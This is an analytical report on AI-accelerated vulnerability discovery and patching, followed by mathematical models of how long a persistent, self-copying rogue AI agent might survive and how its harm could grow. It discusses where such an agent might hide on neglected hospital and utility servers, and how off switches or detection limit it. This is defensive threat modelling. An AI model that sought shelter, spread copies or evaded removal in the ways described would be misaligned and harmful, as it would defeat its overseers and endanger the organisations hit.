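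In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes in May suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's main explanation was that maintainers had not yet had the customary 90 days. That was reasonable at the time but explains less now, because every flaw reported by 22 May had been with its maintainer for at least 164 days by 2 November. Even if all 629 fixes were for those early reports, they would cover only 39% of them. A shortage of people seems the most likely cause. Anthropic had also confirmed hundreds of flaws that it had not yet found time to report.

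AI can write fixes too. Google DeepMind (2025) said that open-source projects had accepted 72 fixes from its CodeMender agent in six months. Companies repairing their own code used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The difference probably has less to do with the models than with who can approve a change. Large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports also make work harder for the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says the backlog has forced the closure of some programmes that reward people for reporting bugs, including one run by the maker of cURL, a common tool for transferring data.

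### Installing them

A fix protects a machine only once it is installed. The best data on how quickly organisations install fixes comes from Verizon's annual study of breaches. The data covers flaws that the US government lists as known to have been used in attacks, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

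Organisations were working at least as much as before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion records from the security company Qualys, counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. This is presumably much shorter than 43 days because a flaw is completely fixed only when an organisation has fixed it on every affected machine. But the number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government's list, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% the year before. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon.

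Verizon's researchers suggest that this may be close to the fastest pace possible while people must review and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for this, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the data supports it.

Finding flaws faster can make this problem worse, at least for a while. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes, and every customer had to install them. The overload began before models like Mythos existed. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that software flaws overtook stolen passwords in 2025 as the most common way into a network, and that Verizon's researchers blame the patching backlog more than attackers' use of AI.

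### Noticing and responding

There is much less evidence on whether AI has made detection faster. The share of intrusions that victims first detected themselves rose by nine percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). AI may have contributed, but median dwell time also increased over the same period.

The figures on response speed come from a few well-equipped defenders. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the July attack in hours instead of days. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes an investigation into the theft of a company's source code, which the thieves could have searched for weaknesses. Mandiant's agents found more than 100 confirmed serious flaws in the code within two days. Both examples concern analysis, so they do not show how quickly an ordinary organisation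 can remove an intruder.

Defenders meanwhile have less time to respond to criminals. Often one group breaks in and another carries out the main attack. The median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This happened mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the drop reflects a change in how criminals cooperate and is not evidence of AI. But a defender who waits a few hours to look at a minor alert will still be too late to stop the second group from getting access.

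### What a negative time to exploit means

Google's researchers also measure how long attackers take to start using a flaw, counting from the release of a fix. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers were using the flaw before a fix existed. Kutscher says this now happens routinely.

The average time to exploit covers only flaws known to have been used in attacks. In 2023 there were 138 of these, out of tens of thousands made public, and attackers used 97 of them before a fix was available, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024). A few very early attacks can also pull the average down. If attackers used 70% of the flaws 20 days before the fix and the other 30% 23 days after it, the average would be about −7 days, even though no flaw was first used close to that time. So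 attackers are not already using the typical newly announced flaw, though they are often already using the ones that matter most.

The number of flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed has not surged. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. This is mildly reassuring, although the latest figures predate the strongest models. Google has also identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believes AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented this.

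### One flaw over 90 days

A worked example shows which of these delays matters most. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0. Attackers start using it on day 1 and a fix comes out on day 5. After that, half of the machines that are still vulnerable get the fix every 30 days. The share still open on day t, for t of at least 5, is

2^(−(t − 5)/30).

On day 90, the share of machines still vulnerable is 2^(−85/30), or 14%. This figure leaves out earlier exposure, so total time vulnerable is also useful. For the average machine it is about 41 days, the sum of the four days between day 1 and day 5 and about 37 of the next 85.

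| Change to the example | Still open on day 90 | Days open to attack, per machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 41 |
| Attackers need 10 days instead of 1 | 14.0% | 32 |
| The fix takes 1 day instead of 5 | 12.8% | 38 |
| Half the remaining machines get the fix every 15 days | 2.0% | 25 |
| 9% of machines never get the fix | 21.8% | 46 |
| 9% never get it, and half of the rest do every 15 days | 10.8% | 31 |

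Installing fixes faster helps by far the most. Producing a fix five times as fast would lower the share of machines still vulnerable from 14% to 12.8%, while installing it five times as fast would lower it to about one in 18,000. A tool that writes fixes in 45 minutes therefore helps much less than its speed suggests if the fixes then wait weeks to be installed.

The example also suggests that attackers have little left to gain from using published flaws faster. Cutting their delay from ten days to one adds nine days of exposure, but cutting it from one day to zero adds only one more. Defenders still have weeks of delay to remove. Attackers can gain more by finding flaws nobody else knows about.

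In practice, machines get the fix faster at first than in the example, but more of them never get it. The formula leaves 59% of machines unpatched after 28 days, compared with 35% in the Qualys data, though the Qualys figure counts from when a flaw joins the government's list, which may be some time after the fix came out. After a year, the formula leaves about one machine in 4,100 unpatched, or 244 in a million. If 9% never got the fix, about 90,000 in a million would remain unpatched. For an agent that only needs somewhere to survive, this difference matters more than anything in the first month.

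An agent that can switch between flaws has a further advantage over a scripted worm. Suppose each machine has ten flaws, each with a 14% chance of still being open. If these chances are independent, at least one flaw is open on 78% of machines. With the faster installation in the table, the figure falls to 18%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since an owner who misses one fix tends to miss others. Fewer machines are therefore vulnerable than calculated here, but those that are may have many open flaws.

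Fixing a flaw also does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Mandiant found that only 32% of intrusions began with a software flaw, so with perfect patching, attackers could still get in by using stolen passwords or deceiving employees over the phone.

### What defenders have that an agent lacks

Defenders arguably start from a much better position. They own the machines, so they can change settings, keep records, cut connections and rebuild a system from scratch. An intruder has to work with whatever access it has. Companies can also search the private source code of their own products, while outsiders usually have only the finished program. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anybody can read, and private code can be stolen, as it was in the theft that Mandiant investigated.

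Defenders as a group also have far more computing power. The final round of the AI Cyber Challenge cost $359,000 in computing and model use. A large software company could spend that every week, but an agent renting ten H100 GPUs for a total of $20,000 a month would take about a year and a half to spend as much. But a small search costs only about $152 per task, which both sides can afford, and an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw.

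Early access to the strongest models may be the defenders' biggest advantage. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, and in October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security teams that pass its checks. The advantage lasts only until attackers have a model that is about as good, and Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have one. Large software companies can do a great deal in a few months, but the maintainers in Anthropic's count had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws after more than five months.

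Defenders may also lack the head start against a lab-internal agent, because it can run on a model that nobody outside the company has. Hugging Face, for example, was defending itself against an unreleased OpenAI model, so the attacker had the newer technology.

The last of these advantages is that defenders can share fixes. When the maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library found in billions of devices, fixed a flaw that would have let attackers impersonate a bank's website, they did the work once for everybody. But attackers also learn about flaws when fixes are announced. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman et al., 2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 agents exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws when given the public descriptions. Because attackers can learn from disclosures, researchers customarily wait about 45 days after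 a fix before publishing the details. The median organisation takes 43 days to install a fix on all its systems, so roughly half of organisations may still be exposed when the details come out.

### Hospitals, utilities and the risk of an outage

Most of these advantages belong to large technology companies. A small water utility may have one person looking after its computers, and its equipment may have to run for 20 years. A hospital often can't update a scanner until the manufacturer has tested the change. Devices that the manufacturer has abandoned may never be fixed. AI can find more flaws in such equipment, but if nobody can repair them, finding them helps only the attacker.

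Automation could help defenders keep pace, but it has its own risks. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person can launch an automated attack with very little infrastructure, whereas an organisation has to fit automated defence into its existing systems and check that it works. They also say that many current defensive agents are good at quick decisions, such as changing a firewall rule, but struggle with unfamiliar networks.

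An attacker can tolerate mistakes that a defender can't. The attacker usually loses little if a break-in fails, but a defender's mistake can affect many machines at once, as when a faulty security update grounded flights in 2024. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system disconnect any of its 20,000 connected devices that looks compromised. Even if the system wrongly suspects each device only once in 10,000 days, it will disconnect an average of two healthy devices a day, and one of them might be monitoring a patient.

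This gives hospitals and utilities a good reason to keep a person in charge of such decisions, even though the decisions then take longer. A sensible compromise is to automate actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking an unfamiliar connection from an office computer, and to test updates on a few machines before sending them to the rest. That would shorten the delay for most machines, but the most sensitive ones would still be protected last.

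### Proving that software has no such flaw

Defenders could keep pace more easily if programs had fewer flaws to begin with. A formal proof can show that a particular kind of failure is impossible, and a computer can check the proof. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs in them.

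Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make this kind of proof easy enough to replace the race to find and fix flaws. Galois specialises in formal proofs, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the 123 libraries are good evidence that such proofs are getting easier. Attackers have no real equivalent, so this is one of the few areas where better AI should mostly help defenders.

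A proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's examples proves that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. No proof about memory will stop an intruder who has a valid password. Machines also benefit only if somebody installs the proven version, so proofs could greatly reduce the number of flaws in new software over the next few years but do almost nothing for the machines that are hardest to update now.

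### When progress on both sides cancels out

Whether better AI helps attackers or defenders depends on what each side is racing to do. Suppose both are looking for the same flaw. Defenders have a constant chance d of finding it each day and attackers have a chance a. If the two searches are independent, the chance that defenders find it first is

d/(d + a).

If attackers and defenders each have a 1% chance per day of succeeding, each has a 50% chance of succeeding first. If AI makes both ten times faster, the speed-ups cancel out and the chance is still 50%.

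They don't cancel if one side starts earlier. If defenders have h days to search before attackers begin, their chance of finding the flaw first becomes

1 − e^(−dh) × a/(d + a).

If each side has a 1% chance per day of finding a flaw and defenders start 90 days earlier, defenders find it first 80% of the time. If both sides become ten times faster and the head start is still 90 days, defenders find it first 99.99% of the time. The same head start helps far more when both sides search faster, because the leader can finish before the other side begins. An attacker who got a much stronger model 90 days before defenders did would benefit in the same way.

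This calculation leaves out the time between finding a flaw and installing the fix. It is a fair guide for Chrome, because Google can write the fix and send it to most users automatically, but a poor one for a hospital, which has to approve a fix before installing it. If attackers become ten times faster and the hospital's approval process doesn't change, many flaws will stay open even if defenders find nearly all of them first.

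The effect on a persistent adversary is therefore likely to be uneven. Where organisations can update their software quickly, an agent may keep losing both its ways in and its places to hide. It would have better prospects on neglected machines. Many of those are too weak to run a capable model, but some are servers in hospitals, schools and utilities, where an agent could do serious harm even without spreading further.

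## When longer survival produces larger disasters

An agent that survives for months on a neglected server will usually do more harm than one that defenders stop within a week. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the total grows in proportion to how long the agent survives. But if harm compounds, a modest gain in survival can make a very large disaster hundreds of times more likely.

### Steady harm

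If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance that an adversary lasts longer than time t is e^(−ht), and its average lifetime is 1/h. An adversary that does harm at a steady rate c must last longer than s/c to do more than s in total. The chance of that is

P(S > s) = e^(−hs/c),

which is an exponential distribution with a thin tail.

An agent that does $1 million of harm a week and lasts ten weeks on average has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing more than $100 million of harm. Doubling its average lifetime to 20 weeks doubles its average harm, but raises the chance of exceeding $100 million to about 1 in 150. Persistence therefore matters even here, though the chance of exceeding $1 billion is still negligible because the agent would have to last 50 times its average lifetime.

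### Harm that compounds

Now let the total harm start at S₀ and grow at a constant rate g, so that S = S₀e^(gt). To exceed s, the adversary must survive for ln(s/S₀)/g. Putting that time into the survival formula gives

P(S > s) = e^(−h × ln(s/S₀)/g) = (s/S₀)^(−h/g).

This is a power law with tail exponent h/g. Each tenfold increase in harm takes the same amount of time, so the same proportion of the surviving adversaries is eliminated during each one.

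*From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) used this mechanism to explain power laws in the sizes of cities, incomes and computer files. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the idea to a 1922 paper by Willis and Yule on the distribution of plants and animals. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the mechanism as a combination of two exponentials, one for growth and one for survival.

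The exponent also has a simple interpretation. It equals the doubling time divided by the median survival time. If half of adversaries survive long enough to double their harm, the exponent is 1. Two illustrative cases show how much this ratio matters:

| | Fast growth, slow removal | Slow growth, fast removal |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 days | 10 days |
| Mean time to removal | 11 days | 5 days |
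| Median time to removal | 7.6 days | 3.5 days |
| Tail exponent | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| Chance of hundredfold growth | 16% | About 2 in a million |
| Chance of thousandfold growth | 6.6% | About 2 in a billion |

Hundredfold growth is almost 100,000 times more likely in the first case than in the second, even though the mean times to removal differ by a factor of only 2.2 and the doubling times by 3.3. Growing a hundredfold takes 20 days in the first case, which is less than twice the mean time to removal, but 66 days in the second, which is more than 13 times the mean.

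When harm compounds, longer survival alone greatly raises the chance of a large disaster. Halving the hazard rate halves the exponent, so each of these probabilities becomes its square root. In the slow-growth case, the chance of hundredfold growth would rise from about 2 in a million to 1 in 770, even though the agent would grow no faster.

Real growth would be erratic, which makes the tail fatter still. Reed and Hughes also consider a process whose average growth rate is μ but which fluctuates randomly with volatility σ. If removal happens at rate ν, the upper tail exponent is the positive solution α of

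½σ²α² + (μ − ½σ²)α − ν = 0.

In the slow-growth case, μ is 0.069 a day and ν is 0.2. If the agent's size typically swings by about 30% a day, so that σ² is 0.1, the exponent falls from 2.9 to 1.8. The chance that the agent is more than a hundred times its original size when defenders remove it rises to about 1 in 7,800. Average growth is unchanged, but a few agents have several days of unusually fast growth before defenders remove them.

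### Removing copies and stopping the population

The hazard rate in these formulas is the chance that the whole adversary stops. For a population of copies, this is quite different from the chance that defenders remove any one of them. Reed and Hughes separate the two in a model they use for biological genera, in which species multiply at rate λ, die out individually at rate δ, and face a rate ν at which some event ends the process for the whole group. If λ is greater than δ, the tail exponent is

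ν/(λ − δ).

Removing individual copies raises δ and slows growth. A shared weakness or a central off switch raises ν and can end everything at once.

Suppose a population of AI copies is already large enough that chance events affecting individual copies average out, and that it would double every three days if left alone. Each day, defenders have a 2% chance of finding a weakness that lets them remove every copy.

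| Share of copies removed each day | Chance of thousandfold growth |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 1 in 46 million |

At 21% the population would shrink. Most of the benefit comes just before that point, so defenders could work hard for a long time and conclude that the clean-up was barely helping. Without a shared weakness, ν is zero, and a large population keeps growing until it runs out of places to spread or defenders remove copies faster than it adds them.

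### When size attracts attention

So far the hazard has not depended on size. Sceptics expect it to rise as an agent grows, because growth requires activity that people can notice. Let the hazard be h + kS, where k measures how much each unit of size adds. The chance of exceeding s becomes

P(S > s) = (s/S₀)^(−h/g) × e^(−k(s − S₀)/g).

The second factor cuts off the power law exponentially once s is much larger than g/k. Below g/k, the tail barely changes.

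A weaker response might add a fixed amount to the hazard for each tenfold increase in size. The tail of the size distribution then falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential cut-off. It resembles the tail of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. The table applies both responses to the fast-growth case, with each adding 0.1 a day to the hazard by the time the agent has grown a hundredfold.

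| Growth | Constant hazard | Hazard rises with each tenfold step | Hazard rises in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 16% | 6% | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 times | 2.7% | 0.05% | Effectively zero |

Even the weaker response makes 10,000-fold growth about 50 times less likely. The worst outcomes therefore depend less on how well defenders catch small agents than on whether defenders become more likely to stop an agent as it grows.

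However, a response that grows with the threat does not always remove the fat tail. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) uses a simple model in which each infected person infects some average number of others. If that average is below one, epidemics stay small and their sizes have an exponential tail. If it is above one, an outbreak either dies out early by luck or keeps growing. If it is exactly one, the sizes follow a power law with exponent ½, so an epidemic 100 times larger is only ten times rarer.

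People might push a growing epidemic towards that point by responding only until it stops growing. Corral calls this account highly idealised, but the same thing could happen with agents. If defenders work hard while a population is growing and turn to other problems once it levels off, they may hold it near the point at which sizes vary most. To cut off the tail of the size distribution, they would have to keep working until they had removed the population.

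### Limits on growth and on harm

An adversary can also run out of targets, which caps its growth. The cap rules out larger sizes but has much less effect on the chance of reaching half the maximum. If the fast-growing agent could reach at most 1,000 times its starting size and slowed down as it approached that limit, it would have a 6.6% chance of reaching 500 times its starting size, compared with 8.7% without the cap.

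The cap strongly affects average harm when the exponent is below 1. If growth in the fast case stopped at 1,000 times the starting level, average harm would be 108 times the starting level. With a cap of 10,000 times, it would be 439 times. In the slow-growth case, average harm is about 1.5 times the starting level with either cap. An estimate of expected harm from a fast-growing adversary therefore depends heavily on how many targets it could eventually reach, which is hard to know in advance.

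An adversary that has reached the cap and holds every machine it can get may keep harming the machines' owners at a steady rate. This would add an exponential tail to the distribution of total harm beyond that point.

Harm also does not always grow in proportion to access. If harm grows only as the square root of the number of machines, the tail exponent for harm is twice the exponent for machines. The fast-growing agent would then need 10,000 times as many machines to do 100 times as much harm, and its chance of doing so would fall from 16% to 2.7%. If each doubling of machines adds only a fixed amount of harm, total harm rises steadily with time and the tail is exponential again. Harm from a botnet could grow in roughly this way if its extra devices have little computing power and hold nothing valuable.

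### Hazards that fade and adversaries that differ

Time may also make an adversary safer. Defenders might give up, delete old records or come to regard the intruder's activity as normal. Let the hazard start at h₀ and decay at rate d. Over all future time it adds up to h₀/d, so the chance that nobody ever removes the adversary is

e^(−h₀/d).

If the hazard starts at 0.1 a day and decays at 5% a day, a fraction e^(−2) of adversaries, or 13.5%, survives indefinitely. After 30 days, 21% remain, compared with 5% under a constant hazard of 0.1 a day. After 90 days, almost 14% remain, compared with 1 in 8,100.

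If such an adversary doubled every three days, it would have a 21% chance of growing a thousandfold and a 15% chance of growing a millionfold. The largest sizes would be nearly as likely as moderately large ones, up to whatever limit the targets imposed. Halving the speed of the decay would greatly lower the chance of permanent survival, to 1.8%.

A population of very different adversaries can produce a similar pattern even if each one faces a constant hazard. Suppose hazards vary between agents according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 a day. The share of agents that last longer than t days is then

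1/(1 + 0.1t).

After 90 days, 10% of the agents remain, and after a year, 2.7%. Defenders remove the conspicuous agents first, so the survivors are increasingly those that were always hard to find. If every agent does the same amount of harm each day, total harm per agent has a power-law tail with exponent 1, even without growth.

This result depends on some agents having hazards very close to zero. If every agent, including the best hidden, faced an extra risk of 1% a day, the share left after a year would fall from 2.7% to 0.07%, and the tail would eventually become exponential. Human intruders stay for a median of two weeks, but some spies stay for years, which suggests that hazards can differ widely between intruders. Nobody has comparable data for AI agents.

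### When more agents make each agent more capable

A constant growth rate also assumes that a large population is no better at spreading than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drop this assumption. Their agents work together on each attempt to obtain more computing power. If N agents succeed with probability p(N), success adds an average of κ agents per existing agent, and a fraction μ of the population disappears in each round. The expected population grows when

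p(N) > μ/κ.

Because p(N) rises with N, there is a critical population size below which the population tends to shrink and above which it grows rapidly, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

In one of the paper's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. Working together helps only slightly, since each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Even so, the model predicts that growth would begin at about 463 agents, or at about 86 if that benefit were roughly twice as large. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink in either case.

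The threshold for a typical population may be higher than this, because the model tracks the average. Suppose each round loses 10% of the agents and a success adds 50%. At a success rate of 20%, the average population stays constant, but a population that succeeds once in five rounds shrinks to 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or 0.92, of its original size. A typical population would need a success rate of about 24% to hold steady, which takes about 1,900 agents in the same example. At rates between 20% and 24%, most populations would shrink while a few lucky ones grew very large, which can also produce a fat tail.

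The model also assumes that computing power never runs short and that larger populations are no easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka do not try to determine whether any real population is near the threshold. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published multi-agent results on hacking-related tasks stop at 16 agents. If success at hacking does rise with the number of agents, tests on small groups will underestimate what a large deployment could do.

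### The mechanism in terrorism and forest fires

The closest application to human adversaries concerns terrorism. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) studied 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. For attacks that killed at least 12 people, the chance of exceeding a given death toll followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. To explain this pattern, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed a version of the Reed–Hughes model in which an attack's potential severity grows exponentially with planning time, while the state has a constant chance of stopping the plot.

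One account contrasts the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had reportedly been in preparation since 1996, with the attempted London bombings of 21 July 2005. The London attackers seem to have copied bombings from two weeks earlier, and none of their main charges exploded. In this account, time matters because it allows hidden preparation, and the harm comes all at once at the end. An AI agent could likewise be dangerous without doing any visible damage while it grew.

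The data do not establish that this mechanism is correct. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) discusses a rival explanation, based on the internal dynamics of terrorist organisations, that produces the same kind of tail. Clauset and colleagues call their own version a toy model and add that the choice of weapon, target or resources would limit severity.

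Forest fires show the risk of assuming constant rates. Reed and McKelvey modelled fires that grow until firefighters or natural causes put them out. If the ratio of extinguishment to growth (h/g) were constant, fire sizes would follow a power law, but records from six regions of North America did not fit a power law over their full range. Firefighters have far better records of growth and removal than anyone has for AI agents, so a constant h/g should be treated as a starting point.

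### Fat tails without persistence

The damage from a weapon can be fat-tailed even if the weapon neither lasts long nor adapts. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that outcomes can be fat-tailed when growth rates are thin-tailed. For example, if every release spreads for exactly 30 days and growth rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5% a day, a release with the average rate grows about 4.5-fold, while one with three times that rate grows 90-fold. The chance of growing more than a hundredfold is 4.6%, and the tail exponent is 0.67.

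A pathogen could produce a fat-tailed distribution of death tolls without adapting to the people fighting it. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) examined 2,500 years of pandemics and concluded that their death tolls are extremely fat-tailed. Corral reanalysed the 72 epidemics in that data and found the evidence inconclusive. The estimated power-law exponent was 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths and 0.45 above about 360,000, and it exceeded 1 at the highest cut-offs. The exponent would be stable if the tail followed a true power law, but would rise in this way if the distribution were lognormal.

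The choice between a lognormal and a power law greatly changes the expected death toll. Corral asks how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average of past cases is about 21 million. Even the fitted lognormal, which has the thinner tail, gives 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gives no finite answer.

Worms can also reach a huge number of victims through one widespread flaw. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) estimated losses from 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The four largest were SoBig at $73 billion, MyDoom at $72.8 billion, Klez at $39.6 billion and ILOVEYOU at $32.3 billion. All four were worms that spread mainly by email between 2000 and 2004, and none could devise a new method of attack on its own.

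NotPetya ranks only tenth on this list, at $13 billion, just behind Conficker at $15.9 billion, even though NotPetya is commonly considered the costliest attack in history. The difference comes partly from adjusting for inflation and partly from the older estimates, many of which rely on a single company, mi2g, that critics accused of exaggerating cyber risks. Johansmeyer acknowledges that the sources are weak. The ranking is too uncertain to show which attack was worst, but it does not support the idea that only a persistent adversary could cause the largest losses.

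So persistence is not necessary for a fat tail, and the steady-harm case shows that it is not sufficient either.

### Tails in past cyber losses

Studies of cyber losses consistently find a tail much fatter than exponential. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that personal identities lost per data breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, whatever the type or size of the organisation. With an exponent below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of events, because a longer record is likely to include a much larger breach. Doubling the record would multiply the total by about 2.7.

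Maillart and Sornette attribute this exponent to the sizes of the victims. A few organisations are far larger than the rest, and the largest possible breach grows faster than an organisation's size. This explanation doesn't require attackers to persist or grow, so we can't treat an exponent of 0.7 in breach data as an estimate of h/g.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study events with more than one victim. A language model sorted the claims into more than 150 such events, and the paper uses the number of victims as a proxy for economic loss. The exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. The data include accidents as well as attacks, and one of the largest events was the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024.

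Henderson and colleagues extend the fitted curve to estimate that a loss of about $200 billion occurs once every 206 years. This estimate is very uncertain, as repeatedly resampling the data gave a standard deviation of 621 years. They also think it may be too pessimistic, because people change their behaviour during a disaster. As NotPetya spread, for example, companies that it had not yet reached switched off their computers. Such responses make a disaster more likely to stop growing as it gets larger, which would make the largest losses, where there is least data, rarer than the curve predicts.

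Other studies do not settle the shape:

- *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites work by Edwards and colleagues in which a lognormal distribution described breach sizes.
- *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fitted hacking breaches equally well. It puts the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records.
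- *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that average losses from 2008 to 2020 were up to about 100 times the median for some types of incident, and that one type was consistent with an infinite mean.

Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cut-off either. A hazard that rises in proportion to size would produce a cut-off, and a shortage of targets would produce an upper limit. The data cannot distinguish these possibilities because they differ most at sizes that nobody has yet observed.

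When several kinds of event contribute to losses, the kind with the lowest tail exponent eventually dominates the largest ones. This gives a rough threshold for persistent agents. If ordinary cyber events have an exponent of about 0.7, persistent agents would make the far tail fatter only if their own exponent were lower, which requires a median survival time more than about 1.4 times their doubling time. That ratio is 2.5 in the fast-growth case, well above the threshold, and 0.35 in the slow-growth case, well below it. Agents below the threshold could still add many moderately large incidents if there were enough of them.

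### Conditions for a fatter tail

The number of attempts matters much more when the distribution of harm has a fat tail. With ten times as many independent adversaries, the worst would typically do about 350 times as much harm in the fast-growth case, but only 2.2 times as much in the slow-growth case. With steady harm, the worst would typically last only about 2.3 average lifetimes longer. The adversaries have to differ for extra attempts to count, because a thousand copies that share a weakness may amount to a single attempt.

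No single condition in the table guarantees a disaster, and some can compensate for others. For example, a sheltered adversary could do great harm without growing quickly, and very fast growth could still be dangerous even if defenders removed most adversaries within days.

| Condition | Effect if it holds | Effect if it fails | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm compounds | A power-law tail, fatter when growth is fast compared with removal | Steady harm usually has a thin tail | Models have copied themselves between prepared machines, but Air and colleagues note that the most capable may need specialised hardware |
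| The hazard does not rise with size | The tail continues until targets run out | Large adversaries become much rarer | Big transfers and bills attract attention, while household devices get little |
| There is no shared off switch | Removing copies only slows growth unless removal outpaces it | One action can end the whole population | Developers and model providers can cut off agents that depend on them; self-hosting copies may still share a weakness |
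| The adversary has shelter | Some adversaries may never be removed | Survival keeps falling with time | State-backed intruders have lasted for years, but there is no confirmed case of a sheltered autonomous agent |
| There are many varied attempts | The worst of them can be far larger than the typical one | Similar agents fail together | Anyone can download an open-weight model, but nobody knows how much the resulting agents would differ |
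| Access can be turned into harm | Harm grows along with the adversary | Growth adds little beyond nuisance | NotPetya destroyed data on a huge scale, while most long-lived botnets did much less damage |
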